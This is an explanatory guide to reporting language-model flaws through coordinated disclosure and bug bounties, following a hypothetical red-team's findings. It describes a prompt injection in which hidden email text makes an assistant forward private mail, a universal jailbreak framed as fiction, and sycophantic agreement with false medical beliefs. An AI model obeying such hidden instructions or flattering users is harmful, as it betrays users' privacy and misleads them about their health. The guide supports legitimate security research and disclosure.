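# Reporting flaws in language models: choosing which findings to submit and rating their severity

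## How vulnerability disclosure works and how language model flaws differ

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a weakness in a product tells its maker privately, and the two agree on when to make it public. Security researchers and software companies developed the procedure over about thirty years, mostly for ordinary programs. People who test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have adopted it and much of its vocabulary. Parts of it fit badly because language models fail in different ways from ordinary programs.

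Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a middle course between telling everybody about a weakness at once, which helps attackers before a remedy exists, and telling nobody, which leaves users exposed to the next person who finds it. Neither extreme is best for society, according to the Carnegie Mellon research behind *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, a guide from CERT/CC, the university's centre for coordinating such cases.

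### From discovery to publication

Suppose an online shop shows a customer someone else's invoice when the customer changes the last digits of a web address. A researcher who notices this opens one such invoice to confirm the problem, then stops and writes privately to the shop's security contact. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies, describes an ideal report as containing a pared-down demonstration of the weakness, a write-up and an assessment of the impact. It advises companies to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to keep these reports out of the ordinary customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

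Next, an analyst at the company tries to reproduce the problem. Many reports fail at this point. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that some leave out a detail the analyst needs and others describe something the company already knows. When reports go to CISA, the US agency, its analysts first check that the weakness is present and look for duplicates, according to the agency's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

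The company rates the severity of a valid report, often on a numerical scale such as CVSS, to prioritize it against the programmers' other work. For the shop, the rating would depend on how many invoices an outsider could read and how easily. Programmers then add the missing check, look for the same mistake on other pages and, ideally, let the researcher confirm that the attack no longer works. Finally, the company publishes an advisory that describes the weakness, its severity and the remedy, and credits the researcher if the researcher agrees. For software that customers install themselves, the advisory normally includes a number from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the customers must still install the fix.

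A recent case followed this path on a large scale. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, while other companies prepared protections before the news came out. The effort took about two months. Another security firm, Wiz, had independently found and reported the same flaw.

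Such rediscovery has led Anthropic, the company behind Claude, to shorten the time it waits before publishing weaknesses it finds in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity issues, and to 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that other models are increasingly likely to find the same bug, so it no longer expects the bug to stay secret for 90 days.

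Under this arrangement, the company learns of a weakness its staff missed and gets time to repair it, but accepts that the weakness will become public. The researcher delays publishing and in return may get credit, sometimes money through a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports), and ideally a "safe harbour", the company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Users learn of the weakness and get the repair at about the same time. CISA and its partners discourage blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, partly because customers are less likely to install an unexplained repair.

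### Vulnerabilities, flaws and jailbreaks

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to break a system's security. The shop's invoice page is an example. The CVE programme links the term to three properties of a system, which are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its data), integrity (they cannot tamper with it) and availability (they cannot knock it out of service).

Many language model failures involve no attacker and affect none of these properties. To cover them, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the broader term "flaw", meaning any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. For example, an image generator whose makers promise pictures free of demographic bias has a flaw if it draws nearly every surgeon as a man. The same pictures from a generator sold as a raw, unfiltered tool might not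 count, because the definition depends on what the makers promised.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For instance, a model that refuses a plain request for a drug recipe may supply one when the user presents the request as part of a story. A universal jailbreak works reliably for harmful requests on many subjects, as when the same fictional frame also yields phishing emails and malicious code. A jailbreak can be universal in this sense without working on other companies' models. However, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "universal flaws" for problems that can affect many systems at once.

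In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, a shopping page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI to recommend one particular kettle. An assistant that complies misleads a user who wanted a fair comparison.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers, such as a hate-speech detector that checks a chatbot's replies before they reach the user. The chatbot's model may still be able to write hate speech even when the product as a whole blocks it. A tester therefore has to be clear about whether the model or the product as a whole has failed.

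### Two hundred raw hits

In a hypothetical example, a small group spends some weeks red-teaming several AI assistants, deliberately trying to make them fail to find their weaknesses. The group collects 200 raw hits, outputs that looked wrong to a tester or to an automated check. Some are the same failure in different words, and others happened once and may never happen again. Each is so far only a finding, a failure seen in testing that nobody has yet accepted as a flaw.

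Three of the findings matter most. In finding A, hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward its user's private mail. Finding B is a jailbreak technique that works on several models and many subjects, including hacking tasks. Finding C is a tendency to agree with users who state false medical beliefs, a form of sycophancy.

Finding A most resembles the shop's invoice case. Private data leaves the system, an attacker benefits, and the company has an obvious place to intervene, for example by making the assistant ask before it forwards anything. Whether a flaw like this needs disclosure depends largely on what the assistant can access. As Cattell and colleagues point out, a basic chatbot might not be vulnerable to prompt injection, while a system that can open someone's email or calendar needs proper disclosure.

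Findings B and C are harder to place. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that divides problems into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, and able to give malicious people meaningful help towards near-term harm, and it must have a specific and feasible technical fix. Transluce puts universal jailbreaks in this group, so finding B belongs there, although it is doubtful that a jailbreak has a specific fix like the invoice page's. Sycophancy, finding C, is a behavioural flaw, and Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing such flaws.

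### Where the old procedure strains

The flaw in the invoice page appears every time anyone tests it. A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a dangerous answer on the next. Suppose finding B succeeds against one model in one attempt in twenty. An analyst who tries it ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing only refusals (0.95 to the tenth power), and may well close a true report as false.

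Everyone expects a model to make some errors, so a single error is not always worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may require only new training data. A report that describes an easy way around the filter is more useful. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once, so no single threshold suits every kind of failure. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts.

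Even a careful measurement can become outdated, because most companies run their models on their own servers and can change them without telling anyone. Users often cannot see which version they are using, and once the company fixes a problem, outsiders can no longer reproduce it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and where the tester was. Claude, for example, has several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Yet most of the twelve reporting systems in the survey collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. If a developer cannot reproduce finding C, the testers may have been wrong, the company may have changed the model, or its analyst may be looking at a different version.

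Finding B can also be phrased in many ways, whereas the shop's flaw is a single missing check. If forty of the 200 hits are finding B in different words, it is unclear whether the group has one flaw to report or forty. Blocking those forty phrasings wouldn't help the company much, because an attacker can write another. Partly for this reason, Transluce reserves the right to withhold some of its attack strings from a report. It can use them later to check whether the developer has fixed the broader issue or only the reported examples.

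A programmer can point to the line of code that fixed a software flaw, but fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining what it is for. For a jailbreak, the fix is often to retrain a safety classifier on examples of the attack. The retrained classifier stops more attacks, but probably not all of them, and it may begin to block harmless requests. The problem can also return in the next version of the model. Cattell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the evidence from each accepted report and use it to retest the model periodically.

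A single language model flaw can also affect several developers' products. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques, one of which worked with almost identical wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own, but thought that their reach across the industry raised the risk. It began notifying companies in early March 2025 and published in late April. The notice mentions statements from "various affected vendors", but lists only one response, from DeepSeek. CERT/CC coordinated that disclosure, but more often the person who found the problem has to notify every affected developer. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers either tell nobody or tell a single developer, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass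 reports on to their competitors.

DeepSeek's reply also shows how much two competent parties can disagree about the same output. The company agreed that this was a jailbreak but denied that it was an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said the model had made up the internal details it seemed to leak. The same notice lists DeepSeek among the services affected by the first jailbreak and, further down, gives its status as "Not Affected".

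The disagreement over finding C goes deeper, because people can accept every fact about the conversations and still differ over whether the assistant was being agreeable, tactful or dangerous. Longpre and colleagues concede that any definition of a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior". A clearer statement of what the model is for would narrow the disagreement, but such a statement is hard to write for a general-purpose assistant.

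None of this proves that AI needs its own disclosure system. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, leave open whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct from traditional ones, and finding A suggests that some are not. A more basic obstacle is that 36 per cent of the 264 AI vendors they studied had no disclosure channel.

The group with the 200 hits has to decide which of them to send. Finding A may sit unread behind a hundred trivial errors if the group sends everything, but sending only three risks discarding something it has not understood. It must also decide whether to report finding A to the company that built the email assistant, the company that trained the model inside it, or both, and how many companies to tell about finding B. One clean demonstration might be enough evidence for finding A, but a tendency like finding C will not show in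 a single conversation. Each report also needs a severity rating. Finding B is hard to rate because it might matter a great deal to a novice and hardly at all to a skilled hacker, and finding C is hard to rate because it has no attacker but could affect anyone who asks about their health.

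## Which findings each reporting channel accepts

An AI company may run one bug bounty for security weaknesses, another for certain safety problems and a third, by application only, for a single kind of jailbreak. Everything else goes to an email address or a feedback button. The same finding can earn thousands of dollars from one company and fall outside another's rules, so the group with the 200 raw hits needs to know what type of finding it has before choosing where to send it.

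Most of the findings fall into one of three types. Finding A, the email assistant that forwards private mail, is a security vulnerability. Finding B, the jailbreak, is a safeguard failure, and finding C, the agreement with false medical beliefs, is a behavioural flaw.

### Three conditions for a security vulnerability

The boundaries of these types are debatable. For a reproducible problem, Transluce's policy depends on whether people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, whether it gives attackers meaningful uplift (help beyond what they already had) towards near-term harm, and whether there is a specific, feasible fix.

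Finding A meets all three criteria. Everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't send its user's mail to a stranger, the stranger can use the contents immediately, and requiring confirmation before forwarding is a specific enough fix.

Finding B is harder to judge. Whether people agree that the behaviour is undesirable depends on the subject. Almost everyone wants a model to refuse to write ransomware, but far fewer people mind if it swears. The uplift depends on the attacker's skill. The condition about a fix is the most doubtful, because a retrained safety classifier may still miss some variants.

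Transluce nevertheless lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, in a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses that are especially severe and widely agreed upon. They qualify because someone could use them for offensive hacking or biological weapons. A narrower jailbreak can also qualify if it directly concerns one of those subjects, but one that only makes a model write insults would normally count as a behavioural flaw.

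Finding C fails the condition about uplift, because no malicious person is exploiting the assistant. It probably also fails the condition about a fix, because the developer would have to train the model to disagree more often and then find out whether it contradicts people who are right. Even the agreement about this finding is only partial, because although everyone would object if an assistant encouraged a diabetic to give up insulin, people differ over how firmly it should correct someone who believes in a harmless herbal tea.

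For a flaw such as sycophancy, Transluce considers whether the developer is likely to fix it during a period of advance notice, and whether keeping it private in the meantime helps or harms the public. Disclosing sycophancy gives attackers nothing useful, and it lets users choose a safer product.

Transluce wrote the test to decide when to warn developers before publishing. Companies do not have to follow it when deciding what to accept or pay for. Their rules match it fairly well on finding A but much less well on finding B.

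### Assistants that obey hidden text

OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that may not meet the usual definition of a security vulnerability. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) invites reports of attacks in which a third party's text takes over a victim's agent, an AI system that acts on the user's behalf, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. Finding A fits this description closely if the email assistant is an OpenAI product.

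The journalist Tom Quinn reported a top reward of $7,500 for this programme, but few people seem to have received close to that. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewarded reports in all and an average payment over the previous three months of $250, the minimum. The essay's preferred explanation for the low numbers is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Too few people may know of the programme, or OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly, but the company publishes too little about its decisions for outsiders to tell.

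OpenAI's separate Security Bug Bounty, which covers conventional weaknesses, pays much more. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that it now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses. Finding A might belong there if the assistant could open mailboxes that its user had never connected to it, because OpenAI sends reports of access beyond a user's permissions to the security programme. If a report goes to the wrong programme, OpenAI's staff may move it to the other.

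A conventional weakness may also get a number in the public CVE catalogue. OpenAI (2025) said in its *CVE assignment policy* that it would assign numbers to technical vulnerabilities that outsiders report and that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data.

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025 and divided its products into three tiers. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest tier includes Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. An attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of these products earns up to $20,000. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in the upper two tiers and up to $10,000 in the lowest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that Gmail is in the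 highest tier and that bonuses can bring a single award to $30,000. If finding A is in Gmail's assistant, it could earn up to $15,000 before any bonus.

The sources appear to disagree about whether Google accepts prompt injections such as finding A. Both news reports list prompt injections among Google's exclusions, but the Effective Altruism Forum essay lists harmful actions that result from them, along with leaks of a user's emails, among the cases Google rewards. The accounts are compatible if Google pays for what an injection does to a victim and not merely for showing that a model obeyed it. The group should therefore open its report with the forwarded mail. If it can show only that the assistant followed a hidden instruction to answer in rhyme, the finding is a content problem in Google's terms.

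Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported in October that Google's bounty programme for open-source software had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities because invalid, AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the reviewers. Google's AI programme is separate, so the freeze should not affect finding A.

Anthropic's position on finding A is less clear. Under the May 2026 version of its main bounty policy, Anthropic offers rewards only for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, and excludes problems with "model content and responses". The policy does not mention prompt injection. But Anthropic does welcome reports of ways to bypass the permission request that its programming agent, Claude Code, makes before running a command. It warns that many of these reports will be duplicates because a broader fix is under way.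 By analogy, the group would do better to report a missing permission check than a model that follows bad instructions.

Testers can also sell finding A to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty, which buys flaws in other companies' AI systems and then contacts those companies. 0DIN long focused on what models could be made to write, but Eddings (2026) announced in *0DIN Expands* that it would also accept prompt injections that make agents leak data, alter files or run code. The flaw must involve private data, and the attack must work without the victim pasting the attacker's prompt into the agent. An email that the assistant reads by itself meets both requirements.

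0DIN's payment is harder to predict. In April 2026 its *Program Scope* for applications offered $1,000 to $5,000 for this kind of leak. 0DIN's terms, updated on 2 October, rate the same leak as low to medium severity, which generally means no more than $2,500. The list of eligible products is also unclear. Eddings mentioned 29 in March, but the April page lists eight. That page also marks prompt injection in Gemini for Google Workspace "N/A", which presumably means 0DIN will not buy it.

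The group can first ask 0DIN whether a flaw is in scope and roughly what it might earn. 0DIN recommends that researchers send a short abstract naming the affected models, and promises to reply within three business days.

The big developers' bounties mostly cover their own products. If a start-up built the email assistant on someone else's model, the group should normally report the flaw to the start-up, because it decides what the assistant may do with mail. But the start-up may not have a disclosure channel. Piao, Li and Woods found that many AI vendors have none.

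### Jailbreaks

The best-paid channels for finding B are private and concern biology. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme but has paid for some in separate campaigns. In July 2026 it made one of these campaigns a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The top reward is for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge, and partial success may earn a smaller award (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Since 27 July the programme has covered GPT-5.6 instead of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes.

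Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers that guard the company's models. The jailbreak must work across a wide range of queries and extract highly specific harmful information about biological threats. Anthropic selects participants from applicants and requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements. It gives participants a set of test questions and grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy.

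"Universal" has a narrower meaning in these programmes than in ordinary speech. Finding B works on many subjects, including hacking, but the group may never have tried it on biology. If it fails there, neither company owes the group anything under its biology programme, however well the technique works elsewhere. The group should not test this by extracting weapons information on its own. It should apply first, because Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a version of its latest model for authorized tests.

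According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 as early as August 2024 for universal jailbreaks that covered both cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. A short programme in May 2025 raised the maximum to $25,000 but covered only weapons of mass destruction.

After redeploying its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic opened a separate channel on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks in that model. Its announcement did not mention a reward. Anthropic also published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and should not block, which the group can use to judge whether finding B bypassed anything important.

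Suppose the group has used finding B to obtain four things from Fable 5:

- **Ransomware.** Anthropic means to block this always, along with other malware and destructive attacks. A jailbreak that produces it is plainly worth reporting.
- **A working exploit for a known weakness.** Security professionals write these legitimately, but Anthropic blocks them for now because it cannot yet tell well enough who is asking. This also belongs in the report.
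- **A list of weaknesses that other available models can find too.** Anthropic blocks many such requests as a safety margin and is not very concerned when one gets through.
- **A repair for a bug that somebody has already identified.** Anthropic wants the model to do this. If the classifier blocked the plain request, it made a mistake, and the jailbreak merely got around the mistake.

Some harmful outputs are not on the list. The cyber classifiers cover a phishing email that delivers malware but not an ordinary scam letter, although another classifier may cover the letter. The group might therefore have a strong report for the cyber channel and many scam letters that add nothing to it.

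Google accepts jailbreak reports through the feedback function in its products but excludes them from its AI bounty. Brown and Jaycox (2024) acknowledged in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that researchers had consistently asked for jailbreaks to be in scope. They described Google's plan, as of December 2024, to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognize duplicates. The programme that followed ten months later still excluded jailbreaks.

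0DIN is the main buyer of jailbreaks unrelated to biology. Until March 2026, it accepted techniques that only produced instructions for making an illegal drug. It now requires a technique to work in at least two of the content categories it tests, such as drugs, nerve agents and the word-for-word reproduction of copyrighted books. Eddings explains that a jailbreak that works in only one category probably exploits a small gap in a model's training, which the developer can close, while one that works in several points to a deeper weakness.

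0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* requires the jailbreak to affect at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, which 0DIN considers too willing to break their own rules. A technique that works only on Grok would fail this requirement, and finding B, which works on several models, would probably pass. A jailbreak that works on only one company's models can still qualify, but 0DIN gives a higher score to one that works on several companies' models.

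The subject matter is more of a problem, because none of 0DIN's five standard tests is about hacking. The group would probably have to repeat finding B on two other subjects before 0DIN would buy it. There are fewer subjects to choose from for Claude models, since 0DIN's *Program Scope* for models excludes jailbreaks about illicit substances for all of them. In June 2026, that page listed a price of $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. Under the October terms, a jailbreak can be rated from low to high severity, and a high rating pays up to $5,000. Either way, a technique that could earn $50,000 from OpenAI if it defeats the biology challenge may earn $1,000 from 0DIN if it does not.

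0DIN also requires a bug to be previously unreported. If the group reports the bug to every affected developer first, it may lose the reward, so it ought to decide beforehand whether the reward matters.

Many of the other hits have no channel that accepts them. Suppose thirty of them show a model revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes its own system prompts. 0DIN lists a price of $100 for extracting one, but marks the category "N/A" for every model on its list. OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that yield only rude language or facts anyone can find with a search engine. The group would lose little by setting such hits aside.

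### Google's argument against bounties for content problems

Google's exclusion covers both jailbreaks and flaws like finding C. Brown and Jaycox, both of Google, gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. The first was that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its effect on other users hard to assess. For example, tricking Gemini into writing an obscene poem produces only the poem, whereas a leak of private mail clearly harms someone.

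They also pointed out that Google pays the first person to report a bug, and that nobody has a good rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. If one tester puts a forbidden request in a story about a hospital and another sets the same story on a spaceship, Google must either pay twice for one idea or explain why the second is a copy. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so a company could keep paying for them without ever coming close to finding them all.

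When the AI programme opened, Google also argued in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) that the feedback function records details its safety teams need for a diagnosis, such as the model version and the user's context. The post described long-term training of the whole model as the remedy. A bounty, by contrast, suits a discrete weakness that a product team can repair. OpenAI appears to hold a similar view, since the Effective Altruism Forum essay quotes it as calling disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

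The argument about sessions is the least convincing for serious cases. If someone uses finding B to write ransomware, the session is private but the victims are outside it. Finding C harms the session's own user, who did nothing wrong.

Duplicate reports are a real problem, but other programmes have found ways to manage it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks and judge them against a fixed set of biology problems, so a tester gains little from rewording a narrow trick. 0DIN splits the reward when two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within a week. The supply of jailbreaks is still not finite, but these programmes show that a company can pay for the most serious ones without paying for all of them.

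These devices would not help much with finding C. A company could list false medical beliefs and pay anyone who got the model to endorse them, but once it had the list, it could run the test itself every week without outsiders. Google's argument is fairly strong here, because bounties are most useful for finding unexpected flaws, and chatbots are already known to flatter people.

Its case for the feedback function is weaker. Missing details about versions and settings ruin many reports, and collecting them automatically would help. But a feedback button suits a single bad answer, and finding C is a pattern across conversations. The group's evidence might be that an assistant accepted a false belief in 60 of 100 conversations when the user sounded confident, and in 15 when the user sounded unsure. Sixty separate complaints would not show that the user's confidence made a difference.

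The other objection is that the company does not have to answer. A company that runs a bounty normally acknowledges a report and tells the researcher what it decided. Google's two statements include no such promise to people who use the feedback function. Anthropic promises in its main policy to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but for jailbreaks and other safety problems it gives an email address and no separate response time. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article in Greek, relays a researcher's complaint that the company does not answer emails about a jailbreak that still works. This is one person's account and cannot show how Anthropic treats most reports, but a sender who was not promised a reply cannot tell whether the report is being investigated slowly or ignored.

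The Effective Altruism Forum essay proposes solving the problem by widening bounties to cover almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm. It also asks companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with their reasons. It makes an exception for harm that could be blamed on simple user error, such as relying on a chatbot's false statement in a critical situation when the product warns of mistakes. It argues that companies should pay for reports of these flaws only once they have become too rare for internal tests to find. Even under this much broader programme, companies might therefore reject finding C today.

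A company could accept both Google's case, which is mainly about rewards, and the objection, which is about replying to reports. It could give each well-documented content report a reference number, have a person read it and tell the sender the outcome, without paying the sender. The main cost would be staff time. The freeze of Google's open-source bounty suggests that this cost can be serious when rewards attract careless reports, which is a reason to try the unpaid version first.

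### Where to send findings A, B and C

Finding C comes closest to qualifying for payment from OpenAI, which may consider a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw could directly harm users and a discrete set of steps would fix it. Bad medical advice can harm a user, but the group would struggle to name the discrete steps, so it would have to depend on OpenAI's discretion.

TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* notes that Google's bounty does not cover content problems such as hallucinations, so the remaining way to report them to Google is the feedback function. Anthropic would accept finding C by email if the group supplied enough detail to reproduce it. 0DIN's "content manipulation" category covers attacks that inject misleading material into what a model reads or writes, so it excludes finding C, which involves no attacker.

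The table lists the most suitable channel at each organization, assuming the affected product or model is in scope. Amounts are maximums unless shown as a range.

| Finding | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hidden text makes an assistant forward mail** | Safety Bug Bounty, $7,500 | AI Vulnerability Reward Program, $15,000 before bonuses | Main bug bounty, if the report shows a failed permission check; scope uncertain | Application flaw, generally $2,500 under the October terms |
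| **B: jailbreak that works on many subjects** | Private biology programme, $50,000, if it defeats the biology challenge | Feedback function, no reward | Private biology programme, $35,000, if it works on the biology questions; cyber jailbreak channel for hacking, no stated reward | Model flaw, $500 to $1,000 in June and up to $5,000 under the October terms, if it works in two tested categories |
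| **C: agreement with false medical beliefs** | Safety Bug Bounty, only at OpenAI's discretion | Feedback function, no reward | Email address for safety problems, no stated reward | No suitable category |

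## Testing whether a finding reproduces and writing it up

Each of the 200 raw hits happened at least once, but a company's analyst will want to reproduce any hit that is reported, and some channels set a minimum success rate. Before reporting anything, the group has to repeat its tests, count the results and check that the apparent successes were real.

### Repeating the test

To test finding A, the group opens two email accounts of its own and fills the first with invented private mail, so that no real person's mail is at risk. It sends that account a message containing the hidden text, asks the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's mail, and checks whether anything has arrived in the second account.

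The group keeps the conditions the same for every attempt and records them: the model version if the product shows it, the website or app, the type of account, the country, the time and any settings. Temperature is an important setting because it controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often refusals by fairly small models changed between otherwise identical runs. The average rate rose from 7.8 per cent at temperature zero to 19.4 per cent at temperature one, so even the lowest setting did not make the models fully consistent. The group should test finding A with the product's ordinary settings, because a test at zero would not accurately measure the risk to users if the email assistant normally runs at a higher temperature.

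Every attempt starts in a new conversation, with the assistant's memory switched off and the mailbox restored to its original state. Otherwise, a record of mail forwarded in an earlier attempt may make the assistant more likely to forward mail again. One lucky success could then lead to others, and the group might learn little more from fifty attempts than from one.

Once the original version has worked several times, the group varies the wording of the hidden text and of the user's innocent request, which an attacker cannot control. Suppose it tries five versions of the hidden text ten times each, and they succeed 10, 9, 8, 6 and 2 times. The group should report each version's result separately, because the overall rate of 70 per cent hides the large difference between the best version and the worst. If it wants to submit only the best version, it should test that version again, because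 the highest score in a set of tests is usually partly due to luck.

It also repeats the test on another day. If 24 of 25 attempts succeed on Monday and 11 of 25 on Thursday, the total is also 35 of 50, but the most likely explanation is that the company changed something in between.

The group should also record failed attempts and how each one failed. The assistant may refuse, ignore the hidden text, draft the forwarded message and ask for permission, or return nothing because the connection dropped. The group should decide in advance how to count each of these. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Franco ran automated attacks on three Claude models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attack that searches through many rewordings succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 8.52 per cent of attempts and against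 Fable 5 in 5.02 per cent. But Fable 5 returned an empty response much more often. Among the attempts that drew an answer, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.13 and 9.74 per cent.

### How many attempts are enough

For attacks that hijack an agent, such as finding A, OpenAI requires success "at least 50% of the time" but does not state how many attempts are needed. If finding A works in 7 out of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be below the threshold. An attack with a true rate of 45 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least 7 times in 10 attempts.

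A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Roughly speaking, a 95 per cent interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of attempts, because the simpler textbook formula can give absurd results (after ten successes in ten attempts, it puts the true rate at exactly 100 per cent with no uncertainty). If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the Wilson interval are:

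(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 7 successes in 10 attempts, this is (0.892 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 40 to 89 per cent. The true rate could be below half, so the group has not shown that finding A meets the threshold. With 35 successes in 50 attempts, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to 56 to 81 per cent, which is entirely above the threshold.

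| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Whole interval above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% | No |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% | No |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% | Yes |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% | Yes |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% | Yes |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% | No |

*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt, which is a sensible minimum for catching flukes. But the table shows that even three successes out of three don't establish that an attack works at least half the time. The last row is useful when a company replies that it could not reproduce a finding, because ten failures in a row are compatible with an attack that works one time in four.

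OpenAI does not ask for a confidence interval, and an analyst may try the attack only a few times. If finding A works 70 per cent of the time and the analyst tries it five times, they have about a one in six chance of seeing two or fewer successes. The group can reduce this risk by including its own count in the report and suggesting that the analyst make at least 20 or 30 attempts.

The intervals assume that the attempts are independent and share the same true rate. If the attempts worked on Monday but not on Thursday, the interval for all fifty is too narrow, and the group should report a separate interval for each day.

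### Lucky hits and rare successes

Large test campaigns produce many successes by chance. Suppose a group sends a model 1,000 different prompts, once each, and each prompt has a 2 per cent chance of producing a forbidden answer. About 20 will succeed. Those 20 are no better than the other 980, but someone who reads only their convincing transcripts may conclude that the group has found 20 especially effective prompts.

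The group can expose the mistake by trying each of the 20 prompts ten more times. About 16 will fail every time, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82 per cent. The group must not count the success that first drew attention to a prompt, because one lucky success followed by nine failures looks like a success rate of 10 per cent, five times the true figure.

The 20 hits may still support one real finding, that the model gives a forbidden answer about 2 per cent of the time however the tester words the request. Whether that matters depends on how often an attacker can try. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Even at 1 per cent per attempt, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and a simple script can make that many within an hour.

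The same formula explains some high published success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own jailbreak, which had 392 tries at each request, and 31 per cent for a rival, which had one. They also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to an older Llama model, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83 per cent of the requests, their automated judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge. A report on finding B should therefore state both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts allowed for each request.

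Two things can make a rare success less dangerous than the formula suggests. If a company suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests, the attacker's chance of success falls from 95 per cent to 18 per cent, unless the attacker has more accounts. The attacker must also recognize the one good answer among 299 bad ones. This is easy with exploit code, which the attacker can run, but hard for a novice who asks for a chemical recipe. Neither limitation applies to Finding A. An attacker can send the email to 10,000 people, and at a success rate of 1 per cent, about 100 of them would lose private mail. The mail would arrive in the attacker's inbox, so the attacker wouldn't need to work out which attempts had succeeded.

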